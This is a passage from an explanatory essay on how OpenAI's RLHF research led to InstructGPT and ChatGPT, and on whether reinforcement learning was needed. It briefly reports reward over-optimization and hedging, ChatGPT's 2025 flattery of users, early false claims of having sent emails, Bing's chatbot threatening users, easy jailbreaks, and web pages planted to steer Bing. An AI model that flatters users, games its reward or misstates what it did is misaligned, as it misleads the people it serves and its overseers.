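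The paper describes InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, with Lowe and Leike as the team leads. In *ChatGPT and InstructGPT*, an Arize AI podcast episode that introduces InstructGPT as the precursor to ChatGPT, Lowe traced the work to the small team behind the early RLHF research. So the alignment researchers put their method into the product themselves.

### What they could reuse

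Ouyang and colleagues kept the three steps of the summarization work (demonstrations, a reward model and PPO) and its KL penalty. They also kept the reward model's loss function, apart from an adjustment for rankings.

| | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reddit posts | Requests from labelers and customers |
| Examples to imitate | TL;DRs by the posters | Answers by labelers |
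| Labelers | about 80 | about 40 |
| Each judgment | Compare 2 summaries | Rank 4 to 9 answers |
| Largest policy | 6.7 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
| Reward model for that policy | 6.7 billion parameters | 6 billion parameters |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Practice outputs | 1 million | 256,000 |

The values of β aren't strictly comparable, because the strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

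As in the summarization project, the team trained new labelers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as often as the researchers in the Reddit experiment had, even though the labelers were judging everything from short stories to questions about history. This is good evidence that the careful labeling of 2020, which had seemed unoriginal to some reviewers, was one of the most reusable parts of the summarization work.

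### Asking customers for instructions

Unlike a summarizer, which does one task, a general assistant must be trained on the full range of requests people might make. OpenAI had few good examples of these because GPT-3 users had learned to write text for it to continue and rarely gave it plain instructions.

The team therefore began by having labelers invent requests. Some could be about anything, as long as they were varied. Others included several worked examples, such as tweets labeled by mood. The rest were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API. The team trained a first version of InstructGPT only to imitate labelers' answers to these requests, and gave it to some customers in January 2021.

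After that, customers supplied most of the requests. OpenAI collected what they typed into its Playground web page, where it notified them that it might use their text for training. The team took at most about 200 requests from any one customer and removed personal details from the training data. Labelers wrote most of the 12,725 requests in the demonstration data, but customers wrote 80% of the 33,207 in the ranking data and all of the 31,144 that the team used for PPO.

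Only 4% of the API requests asked for a summary, the task studied in the earlier research. About 46% asked the model to write something, 12% were general questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat. The Reddit work could not have supplied this data, and a competitor without a popular API would have struggled to collect it.

### Forty labelers and one reward model

The requests could also be offensive, political or distressing. This had rarely been a problem with the Reddit posts, because the researchers had filtered them. The team tested applicants on whether they noticed sensitive material, ranked answers as the researchers did and wrote good responses to delicate requests. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

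The labelers ranked four to nine answers to each request, so one reading produced 6 to 36 paired comparisons. At those rates, 33,207 requests would yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, compared with the Reddit team's 64,832.

In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model was trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted, learning details of its training data that didn't help with new answers. The team solved this by processing all the pairs for one request together. This also took much less computation, because the reward model had to evaluate each answer only once.

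The team used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of policy, including one almost 30 times larger. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable, and using it would have greatly increased the computation PPO required. In early tests, policies trained with the smaller reward model were equally good.

### The alignment tax

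PPO training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including questions about short passages and translation from French to English. Alignment researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that people who cared about those tasks would prefer the original model, which was worse at following instructions, and wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

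The Reddit team had little reason to look for this problem, since nobody expected a summarizer to do other tasks, such as translating French. The problem matters much more in a product that customers use for many different tasks.

To reduce these losses, the researchers combined each PPO update with an ordinary update for predicting text, using passages from GPT-3's original training text. They used eight of these passages for every practice answer. The losses became smaller on all the tests, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on one, though it still scored lower on translation and on two tests of reading comprehension. The added text made little difference to labelers' preferences.

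A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. It greatly reduced the model's reward and never fully restored its reading-comprehension scores, probably because the penalty applied only to the model's answers to customers' requests and so did little to protect skills that customers rarely asked for. Mixing in old text also has a disadvantage, because some of that text contains the behavior the researchers were trying to remove.

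The alignment tax is the clearest sign that the 2020 method was unfinished. The team found a simple fix without needing a new theory.

### What came from the book project

InstructGPT owes much less to the book experiment. The InstructGPT paper mentions one technical similarity, which is that the supervised model in both projects began to overfit, by the usual measure of prediction error, after a single pass through the demonstrations. But people's ratings of InstructGPT kept improving with further training, so the team made 16 passes.

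The summarization research may have influenced InstructGPT in other ways, but these have to be inferred. The book team had already applied reinforcement learning to a model with 175 billion parameters, while the Reddit team had stopped at 6.7 billion. The book team had also asked labelers to write demonstrations, as the InstructGPT team did. The book and InstructGPT projects shared five authors, so some practical knowledge probably passed between them. It could have gone in either direction, since customers had access to the first InstructGPT eight months before the book paper appeared.

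InstructGPT did not use task decomposition. Labelers read the whole request and ranked complete answers, without summaries or other help from a model. The Reddit labelers had also worked without such help, but they were often in a slightly better position because they could check each claim against the post. Someone judging an answer about ancient Greece had to rely on what they knew or could find out. The researchers generally told labelers to skip requests beyond their expertise, which is sensible for collecting good data but avoids the problem of scalable oversight.

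### What the labelers preferred

Axios reported an example of the improvement from Leike in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. To give GPT-3 a fairer chance, Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make it follow instructions. Almeida's text worked better, and GPT-3 improved when it was placed before every request, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of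 GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The labelers who supplied the training data also judged the results, a weakness that a commenter had pointed out in the Reddit experiment. This time the team also hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first did. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT on requests that customers had written for GPT-3. These checks make the main result convincing, at least for the kind of work that OpenAI's customers wanted.

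Some of the other gains were smaller:

- **Made-up content.** On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only the material supplied, InstructGPT added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.
- **Truthfulness.** On TruthfulQA, a test full of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues reported truthful and informative answers about twice as often. Elsewhere in the same paper, they called the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its size.
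- **Offensive text.** InstructGPT produced about 25% less of it than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be offensive it was much worse than GPT-3.
- **Bias.** Tests of stereotypes about gender and other groups found no significant improvement.

InstructGPT also had some odd faults. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this. The team suspected that labelers had rewarded modest answers, as instructed, and that the reward model had learned to do the same. This resembles the over-optimization of the Reddit summaries, although InstructGPT's answers were still readable.

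Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation might be that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. During training, they had told labelers to put helpfulness first. In the final tests, they told labelers to prioritize truth and harmlessness, which they said they really cared about. They left teaching the model to refuse for later work.

### Sixty petaflop/s-days

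Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a quadrillion calculations per second. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and training with PPO and text from GPT-3's original training data took 60, about 1.6% as much as training GPT-3.

That figure leaves out the labelers' wages and the failed experiments. Ouyang and colleagues said that the total including these was still a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but they didn't publish the amount. The figure also leaves out the years of research since 2017 and the cost of the base model.

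The result for the small model may have mattered even more to a business. GPT-3 is about 135 times the size of the smallest InstructGPT, so generating each word takes very roughly 135 times as much computing. The small model holds less knowledge, but customers often want a reasonable answer to a simple request. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

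OpenAI announced the models on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Lowe and Leike argued there that the training could not teach a model much that was new, because it used less than 2% as much computing and data as pretraining. They thought the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out.

Both sides of the later dispute can use this argument. It supports Christiano's view that RLHF adds few of the abilities that make AI dangerous. But it also closely fits Habryka's description of a commercial bottleneck, since an ability is hard to sell if customers can't get the model to use it.

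### The models that customers received

OpenAI said in the announcement that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, OpenAI had tried InstructGPT with selected customers in 2021 and was now making it the default. Most readers assumed that customers were getting the models described in the paper.

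In a footnote, OpenAI said that the models in its API had learned from the same human feedback through a "similar but slightly different" method. Later in 2022, it explained in an index of its models that it had trained the API's InstructGPT models, without PPO, to imitate demonstrations and model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

| Date | What OpenAI released | How it trained the model |
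|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | First InstructGPT, for some customers | Imitating demonstrations |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT models as the API's default | Imitating demonstrations and top-rated answers |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model |

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* called text-davinci-003 "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model". OpenAI released the model two days before ChatGPT and almost 27 months after the Reddit paper.

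People who had been studying the earlier models were surprised. *Mysteries of mode collapse* had attributed the strange, repetitive habits of text-davinci-002 to RLHF. A correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, acknowledges that dozens of people had heard this theory over several months and none had objected. The difference from RLHF may be smaller than it sounds. Leike said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those had been trained with PPO, the new models would have learned some of its effects by copying their answers.

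An online post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of lying for ten months. A commenter replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied but had done little to correct an easy mistake. The footnote supports the commenter, but readers could easily be confused because OpenAI described one method at length and mentioned the other in a footnote.

The delay matters more to the "production-ready" claim than the wording does. The 2020 work gave OpenAI a method that transferred well to a much broader task. But the first models the company sold as InstructGPT omitted the step the Reddit team had worked hardest to get right, and OpenAI evidently thought them good enough to be the default. The first part of the method to reach customers was the careful collection of human judgments.

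### Happy customers as evidence of alignment

Ouyang told Arize AI that the overall goal was to train the model to be a useful assistant or tool. In the paper, he and his colleagues presented the model as progress in alignment as well as a better product. They wrote that alignment research had mostly consisted of theory, toy problems and public datasets, and that they had now tested its techniques on a system with real customers. This gave them quick feedback on what worked and forced them to keep up with the rest of the field.

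The researchers also pointed to signs that the ability to follow instructions generalizes. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about computer code, although its training data contained little of either. Ouyang said in his talk that none of the labelers were programmers, and guessed that the variety of customers' requests explained the result. There had been hints of the same kind of generalization in the book experiment. But the evidence from InstructGPT was a collection of examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the model generalized this way.

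OpenAI's researchers anticipated the objection that companies routinely tune models on human data, so doing it at OpenAI shouldn't obviously count as alignment research. They answered that other companies want good performance on one particular use, while they were trying to align general-purpose systems. This is a fair description of their motives. But a more obedient model is just as easy to sell whatever its makers intended, so the answer wouldn't satisfy critics such as Habryka, who worry about the work's effect on the industry.

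The researchers admitted that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but said that RLHF is a building block for several proposed solutions, and cited the book experiment as an example. Customers are a poor guide to those problems because they notice when a model ignores their instructions but are much less likely to notice a plausible but wrong answer. A company that learns from customers will therefore get the most feedback about faults that people could already see.

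The test with customers was also less direct than the paper suggests. Customers wrote the requests, but paid labelers judged the results without knowing what the customers wanted the answers for. The models customers used every day in 2022 were not the ones evaluated in the paper.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the wishes of its labelers, the researchers and OpenAI's customers. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and the researchers wrote their instructions. The customers were not typical of the public, because they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. A customer's wishes could also conflict with those of its users, since a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for longer than they would like.

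Something similar happened with ChatGPT in 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw an update because the model flattered its users. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's own explanation, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, described a process that still began by training a base model on ideal responses. InstructGPT's labelers were not part of the conversations and worked from written instructions, so they had less reason than ChatGPT's users to reward flattery.

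## Whether ChatGPT needed the reinforcement-learning step

For most of 2022, the InstructGPT models that OpenAI sold had been trained without reinforcement learning. Developers still bought them, so perhaps ChatGPT didn't need it either. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have made much the same impression if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations, but Habryka disagreed. The question matters for judging how much OpenAI's safety researchers contributed to ChatGPT's success, because they developed its version of RLHF, while any company could have tried the obvious idea of writing example conversations.

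### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, described its origins in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He had earlier worked on WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser. The team decided that the next version should hold a conversation, because people usually want to ask follow-up questions and sometimes need to clarify what they mean. They built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and worked on it for most of the year. The browser became less important because the model already contained so much information.

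Chat was something of a sideline at OpenAI, whose main reinforcement-learning effort went into the instruction-following models it was selling. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, researchers applied the same methods to it, and the results were so exciting that people forgot about chat for a while. But these early versions of GPT-4 were unreliable, and Schulman recalled that they sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". The chat team kept working, and eventually mixed its conversations with the instruction data to combine the strengths of both.

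In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said that it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods as InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI also converted its InstructGPT data into dialogue. To get rankings, it picked chatbot messages at random from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train reward models, trained the chatbot against them with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

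Christiano and Habryka had argued about whether OpenAI wrote example conversations to train ChatGPT. Habryka expected good conversations to take much more effort to produce than rankings. Christiano bet that OpenAI had written some, and it had. He also said that written examples give finer control over a model's behavior, but that supervised fine-tuning still "is worse." Christiano thought the written examples mattered most, so the dispute is about how much the rankings and PPO added to them.

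### A launch with few expectations

Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for MIT Technology Review three months after the launch. They had thought of it as a research preview, a way to get feedback from the public. OpenAI made it free and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for reports of problems. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists, knew how many general-purpose chatbots had come before it and thought the odds were against this one, though the beta testers had liked it. Schulman expected it to gain a following but not to become a mainstream success. Leike said the team still didn't understand why it had spread so fast.

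Schulman's biggest concern was that the model made things up. But InstructGPT and other language models were already available, so the team thought ChatGPT would be acceptable to release if it did better than those models. Limited tests suggested that it was a bit more factual and a bit safer. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said ChatGPT had produced some unwanted outputs, but only kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced.

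This weakens the argument that OpenAI would never have dared to release a chatbot without RLHF. The company was comparing ChatGPT with the models it already sold, including text-davinci-002, which was trained without PPO. A chatbot trained only by imitation might have passed the same test. However, Agarwal told Heaven that the team felt comfortable partly because training on human preferences had taught the model to refuse many requests.

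### Several changes at once

ChatGPT differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 in its base model, its training on dialogue, its use of RLHF and its free chat window. The public had mostly missed the two years of progress between them, so people saw all the improvements at once.

| Model | Base model | Trained mainly on dialogue | Reinforcement learning | Free chat window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | No | No | No |
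| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bing's chatbot | Early GPT-4 | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

Nobody released the model that would settle the matter, a GPT-3.5 trained only to imitate good conversations and offered free in a chat window.

The better base model alone can't explain the ChatGPT boom. Leike pointed out that nearly the same models had been in the API for almost a year, and Schulman said ChatGPT's scores on standard tests were not very different from those of the earlier models. ChatGPT was easier to access and use.

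ChatGPT's makers gave much of the credit to the dialogue training. Fedus said that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman told Patel that completing text helpfully is a poorly defined task, which confuses both the model and the people labeling its answers. But most people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so labelers could more easily tell what to aim for, and the model had a more coherent personality and a better sense of its own limits. Schulman thought that text-davinci-003 in a chat window would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. The older model was good at writing and poetry, but weaker on facts and on recognizing what it couldn't do.

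Fedus and Schulman were comparing ChatGPT with earlier models that they regarded as also having RLHF, so they talked about what was new. Their comments show that dialogue training added something to RLHF, but not what it would have achieved without RLHF.

### Demonstrations against comparisons

The best-controlled evidence on that point comes from a small experiment in the book project. The Reddit experiment had not shown whether comparisons were a better use of labelers' time than good demonstrations. Wu and colleagues had the same labelers produce both. To save time, they tested only short passages from the openings of books, with a 6-billion-parameter model.

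Researchers trained three versions of the model to imitate 5,000, 10,000 and all 20,000 demonstrations, respectively. They then gave the first two versions one round of reinforcement learning, using about as many comparisons as demonstrations. The version trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as the one that had only imitated 10,000 demonstrations. The version trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than the one that had imitated 20,000. The gains from imitation had begun to level off, and an additional comparison now improved the model much more than an additional demonstration.

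Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect. If a comparison takes one unit of time, a demonstration takes three.

| Training data | Units of labelers' time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 20,000 | About equal to the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 30,000 | About equal to the row above |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 40,000 | Significantly better than the next row |
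| 20,000 demonstrations | 60,000 | Significantly worse than the row above |

In both cases, reinforcement learning saved a third of the labelers' time without reducing quality. A company without RLHF could have offset some of this advantage by paying for more demonstrations, and it would have avoided the extra computing and specialists that PPO requires.

InstructGPT's demonstration data had 12,725 requests, which is within the range where comparisons became worth collecting in the book experiment. That exact range probably doesn't apply to a general assistant. Summarizing a passage is one task, while an assistant has to handle thousands, so demonstrations may stay useful for longer.

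The InstructGPT results seem to favor reinforcement learning more strongly. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the version that Ouyang and colleagues trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. But InstructGPT had more human help, because it learned from the labelers' rankings as well as the same demonstrations. The test shows that rankings and PPO improved a supervised model, but not what the labelers could have achieved by using the time they spent ranking to write more demonstrations. A preference rate also doesn't measure how much better the answers were. A model could win 73% of the time by margins that an ordinary user would hardly notice.

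Ouyang and colleagues also showed that imitation depends heavily on the examples. They trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred the resulting models' answers to those of the model trained on OpenAI's own demonstrations only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classifying a text, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas. So a rival relying on imitation in 2022 would have needed good examples of what people actually ask for, and the public data was a poor substitute.

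### Learning from the model's own answers

Imitation also has a weakness that more examples don't necessarily fix. OpenAI noted in its announcement that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a demonstration reflects what its writer knows. Suppose a trainer answers a question about an obscure battle and gives the correct date. A model that has never come across the date can't learn from this example how to work it out, but it may learn to always supply a date.

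Ranking avoids part of this problem because the model writes the answers. If one answer is "I don't know" and another contains a made-up date, the trainer can rank the first one higher. But the trainer has to notice that the date is made up, and OpenAI acknowledged that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered. The rankings also made ChatGPT wordy, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. OpenAI attributed this partly to over-optimization and cited the Reddit experiment.

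Schulman came closest to answering this question when Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. He thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even excellent answers are hard for a model to fit if they are unlike anything it would produce itself. Without reinforcement learning, he would have had people edit the model's own answers, trained it on the edited versions and repeated the process. He said that could have got "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial".

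Schulman's opinion is the best-informed one available, and he had little reason to play down reinforcement learning, since he had led the development of PPO. But he was guessing about something OpenAI didn't try. If he is right, Christiano was right that ChatGPT could have managed without PPO, but too optimistic if he meant that training on well-written conversations would be enough. A company would have needed to keep collecting human judgments of its model's answers as the model changed. The summarization team had spent years learning to do that, and this knowledge may have been a more important contribution than PPO.

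OpenAI could also have combined the two approaches more than this suggests. The trainers who wrote ChatGPT's example conversations could see model-written suggestions, so some examples were probably already close to what the model would say. In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had also suggested that labelers could edit a model's answers, or that a model could simply imitate the answers people liked best.

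Some faults took very little data to fix. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber, though they could do neither. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining its limits fixed this, even when mixed in with the other training data. He said the fix also worked for abilities the examples didn't mention. This supports Christiano's view that companies could have patched many obvious problems with cruder methods.

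### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI sold one model, text-davinci-002, that was trained to imitate answers people had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Both came from the GPT-3.5 family, so they provide the closest thing to a direct comparison. Christiano had seen such comparisons and thought the difference was real but modest.

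When text-davinci-003 came out, Scale published its own comparisons with text-davinci-002. In one, both models sorted 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as good as the older model had been with examples.

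The reinforcement-learning model was therefore better at working out the task from a plain request, but no better at doing it. Developers who knew how to write prompts would have gained little from this, while people who had never used a language model, for whom ChatGPT was made, would have gained a lot. It was reasonable for Christiano to call the difference modest and for Habryka to call it commercially important.

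The newer model, text-davinci-003, also explained its answers better in about three-quarters of a sample of 100, even though only text-davinci-002 had an example to follow. It could write a rhyming poem, which the older model mostly failed to do. But it was wordier, averaging 42 words when Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Across a sample of 60 articles, the newer model's summaries were about 65% longer. Scale usually found the extra text helpful, but people in the Reddit experiment had also tended to prefer longer summaries, so some of the newer model's appeal may have come from length.

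None of this isolates the effect of PPO. OpenAI said in its index of models that it generally used the best data available at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as a different training method. Scale supplied the human feedback for that model and had an interest in a good result. The comparison would understate what reinforcement learning adds, however, if text-davinci-002 was trained to copy answers from models trained with PPO.

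### The average answer and the worst one

All of these tests measured ordinary answers to ordinary requests. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot also has to consider its worst answers, which can be bad even when its ordinary answers are good.

Suppose two models are equally good on average, but one gives an appalling reply once in every 1,000 replies and the other once in every 100,000. A test with 250 questions would probably miss the difference, since the worse model has a 78% chance of giving no appalling replies. According to the UBS report, about 13 million people a day were using ChatGPT in January 2023. If each had received one reply a day, the worse model would have produced 13,000 appalling replies a day and the better model 130. Many users also try to provoke such replies, so the real numbers would be higher than a random sample suggests.

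RLHF would plausibly help more with the worst answers than with the average one. Demonstrations show a model what to say but give it no direct information about the bad replies it might otherwise produce. Training on top-rated answers has the same gap, because it discards the bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes some bad replies, the reward model gives them low scores, and the model becomes less likely to write them again. This works only for bad replies that appear during training and that the reward model correctly scores as bad.

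In the InstructGPT paper's test of offensive text, however, the version trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic of OpenAI's models. But labelers also liked its responses least and judged that they followed least well from the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or garbled responses. A chatbot like that would have been safe to release, but it probably wouldn't have spread by word of mouth.

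A model trained with RLHF also behaves only as well as its labelers ask it to. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first during training, and the model became very offensive when told to. But Leike told Heaven that ChatGPT's trainers wanted the model to refuse when a user asked for something it wasn't supposed to do, to make clear that it was an AI, and not to claim abilities it didn't have. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which soon became familiar to users, came out of this process because trainers kept ranking it highly, though nobody had written it into the rules. Demonstrations of refusals could presumably have taught some of the same behavior.

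RLHF also did not make ChatGPT very hard to abuse. Within weeks, users had got it to write songs about God's love for rapist priests and malware for stealing credit card numbers. Agarwal admitted that it was quite easy to write prompts that got around its refusals, although she also described the methods as convoluted. OpenAI ran a separate filter alongside the model to catch unsafe content. After the launch, it also began having one chatbot attack another and adding the successful attacks to the training data. ChatGPT's output was embarrassing only occasionally, and RLHF was one of several reasons.

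### What Bing's chatbot showed

In February 2023, a few weeks after Christiano published his defense, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening its users. Habryka thought this might be the missing experiment. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft had trained the chatbot on transcripts of conversations without using RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next-best method had produced a product that wasn't commercially viable. Users of the forum 4chan had been trying to misuse ChatGPT for months with much less disastrous results. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to turn to RLHF, and offered to bet that if it relied on more supervised training instead, the failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

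The argument depends on how Microsoft trained the chatbot, which outsiders didn't know. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing used a next-generation model that Microsoft had customized for search and that incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. It didn't specify whether those advances included RLHF. Many people correctly believed the model was GPT-4.

Even if Gwern's guess was correct, Microsoft may just have done the supervised training badly. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that Bing's chatbot repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. This participant thought that supervised training on highly rated answers could give much better results. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained skeptical.

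Bing's chatbot also had a harder task because it searched the web and read the results, and some users deliberately tried to get pages into those results that would steer its behavior. ChatGPT didn't have this weakness at the time because it couldn't search. A commenter who raised this point still agreed with Habryka's larger point that results on tame test questions are little evidence of how well a model will withstand deliberate abuse.

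Schulman's account of 2022 gives another reason to doubt that the wild behavior of Bing's chatbot is good evidence that Microsoft left out RLHF. The early versions of GPT-4 that gave unhinged outputs had already been through OpenAI's instruction-following training, which he described as the company's main reinforcement-learning effort. Bing's behavior may have had more to do with a new and more powerful base model that nobody had yet learned to control.

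Bing's failure shows that a strong base model, dialogue and a free chat window weren't enough to guarantee good behavior. This is evidence against explaining ChatGPT's success by its interface alone, but it is only weak evidence about whether careful imitation would have worked.

### Newer experiments

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) later compared the two kinds of training under better conditions in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but the researchers then changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning had made the models better at the new version of the game, while supervised training had made them worse. But the models still needed some supervised training first, to get them to answer in a usable format.

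In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that, for the same improvement on a new task, reinforcement learning damaged a model's existing abilities less than supervised training did. Their explanation was that a model practicing on its own answers stays closer to where it started. This is consistent with Schulman's remark that human-written answers are hard for a model to fit, and with his belief that repeated training on edited model answers would recover much of the benefit.

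These results make it more likely that reinforcement learning helped ChatGPT handle requests unlike those in its training data, which was important because millions of people were using it for whatever they liked. They don't establish how large the effect was in 2022. In the card game, a program could check whether an answer was right, while ChatGPT's reward model could only predict what people would like and could give high scores to bad answers. Test scores also don't measure how many people would have returned to a slightly worse chatbot the next day.

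Newer models that learn by imitation are also a poor guide to what imitation could have done in early 2022. Their base models' training data includes many conversations with chatbots, and their developers can have them imitate the answers of models trained with RLHF. A company avoiding RLHF at that time would have had to get nearly all of its good example conversations from people.

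## Whether others would have done it, and how much time was gained

Schulman thinks a team could have come close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, by repeatedly training a model on corrected versions of its own answers. If so, a company with no RLHF experts might have started the boom. Several companies had promising chatbots by late 2022, but most had not offered them freely to the public. The companies that used RLHF employed people who had worked on safety at OpenAI.

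### Who was close by November 2022

| System | When | Trained with RLHF? | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Announced May 2021, shown as a limited demo in May 2022 | Not as of early 2022 | Google |
| FLAN | September 2021 | No | Google |
| T0 | October 2021 | No | An open research collaboration |
| Anthropic's assistants | First paper December 2021, first Claude trained in spring 2022 | Yes | Founders from OpenAI |
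| Sparrow | September 2022 | Yes | DeepMind, in a project led by Irving |
| Character.AI | Public test version September 2022 | Not known | Founders from Google's LaMDA team |

The table supports Habryka on one narrow point. Only Anthropic and DeepMind had definitely trained an assistant with RLHF, and both had hired from the same small group. Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager, ran Anthropic. Amanda Askell was an author of both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's first paper, which proposed using language assistants as a test bed for alignment research. The InstructGPT paper describes the Anthropic paper as concurrent work and notes that Askell did her work on InstructGPT while still at OpenAI.

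DeepMind would have been more likely than Anthropic to do this work independently, because its researchers had helped write the 2017 paper on Atari games and robots. They could have returned to the method without Irving. But DeepMind's leaders doubted at first that language models would get very far, so the researchers might have taken longer.

The table also supports Christiano, because it includes chatbots that didn't obviously depend on the work of OpenAI's safety team. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented or famous characters, impressed its users. One participant in the online discussion of ChatGPT thought that Character.AI's makers had mostly used prompts and training on role-play conversations, though they might also have used RLHF. Making things up is much less of a problem for a character than for an assistant, so Character.AI's success doesn't show that the same methods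 would have produced a good assistant.

After early 2022, it is impossible to tell who would have developed RLHF independently, because OpenAI had published a detailed description of InstructGPT and any company could copy the method.

### FLAN and T0

FLAN and T0 were attempts to teach models to follow instructions without collecting new human judgments. Researchers took a wide range of existing language tests, added a written instruction to each task, and trained a model on them. Several groups had found that this also improved a model's performance on kinds of tasks it hadn't been trained on.

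The versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained on the FLAN and T0 data did only about as well as an ordinary GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time, each plus or minus about 4 percentage points.

The demonstrations probably contributed more to these wins than RLHF did. The model that only imitated OpenAI's demonstrations already won about 70% and 73% of the time. Rankings and PPO added only 6 to 8 points, though the answers may have improved by more than that suggests.

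Google could easily have afforded labelers to write such demonstrations, but without a popular API it would have had more trouble finding realistic requests for them to answer.

### Human feedback outside OpenAI

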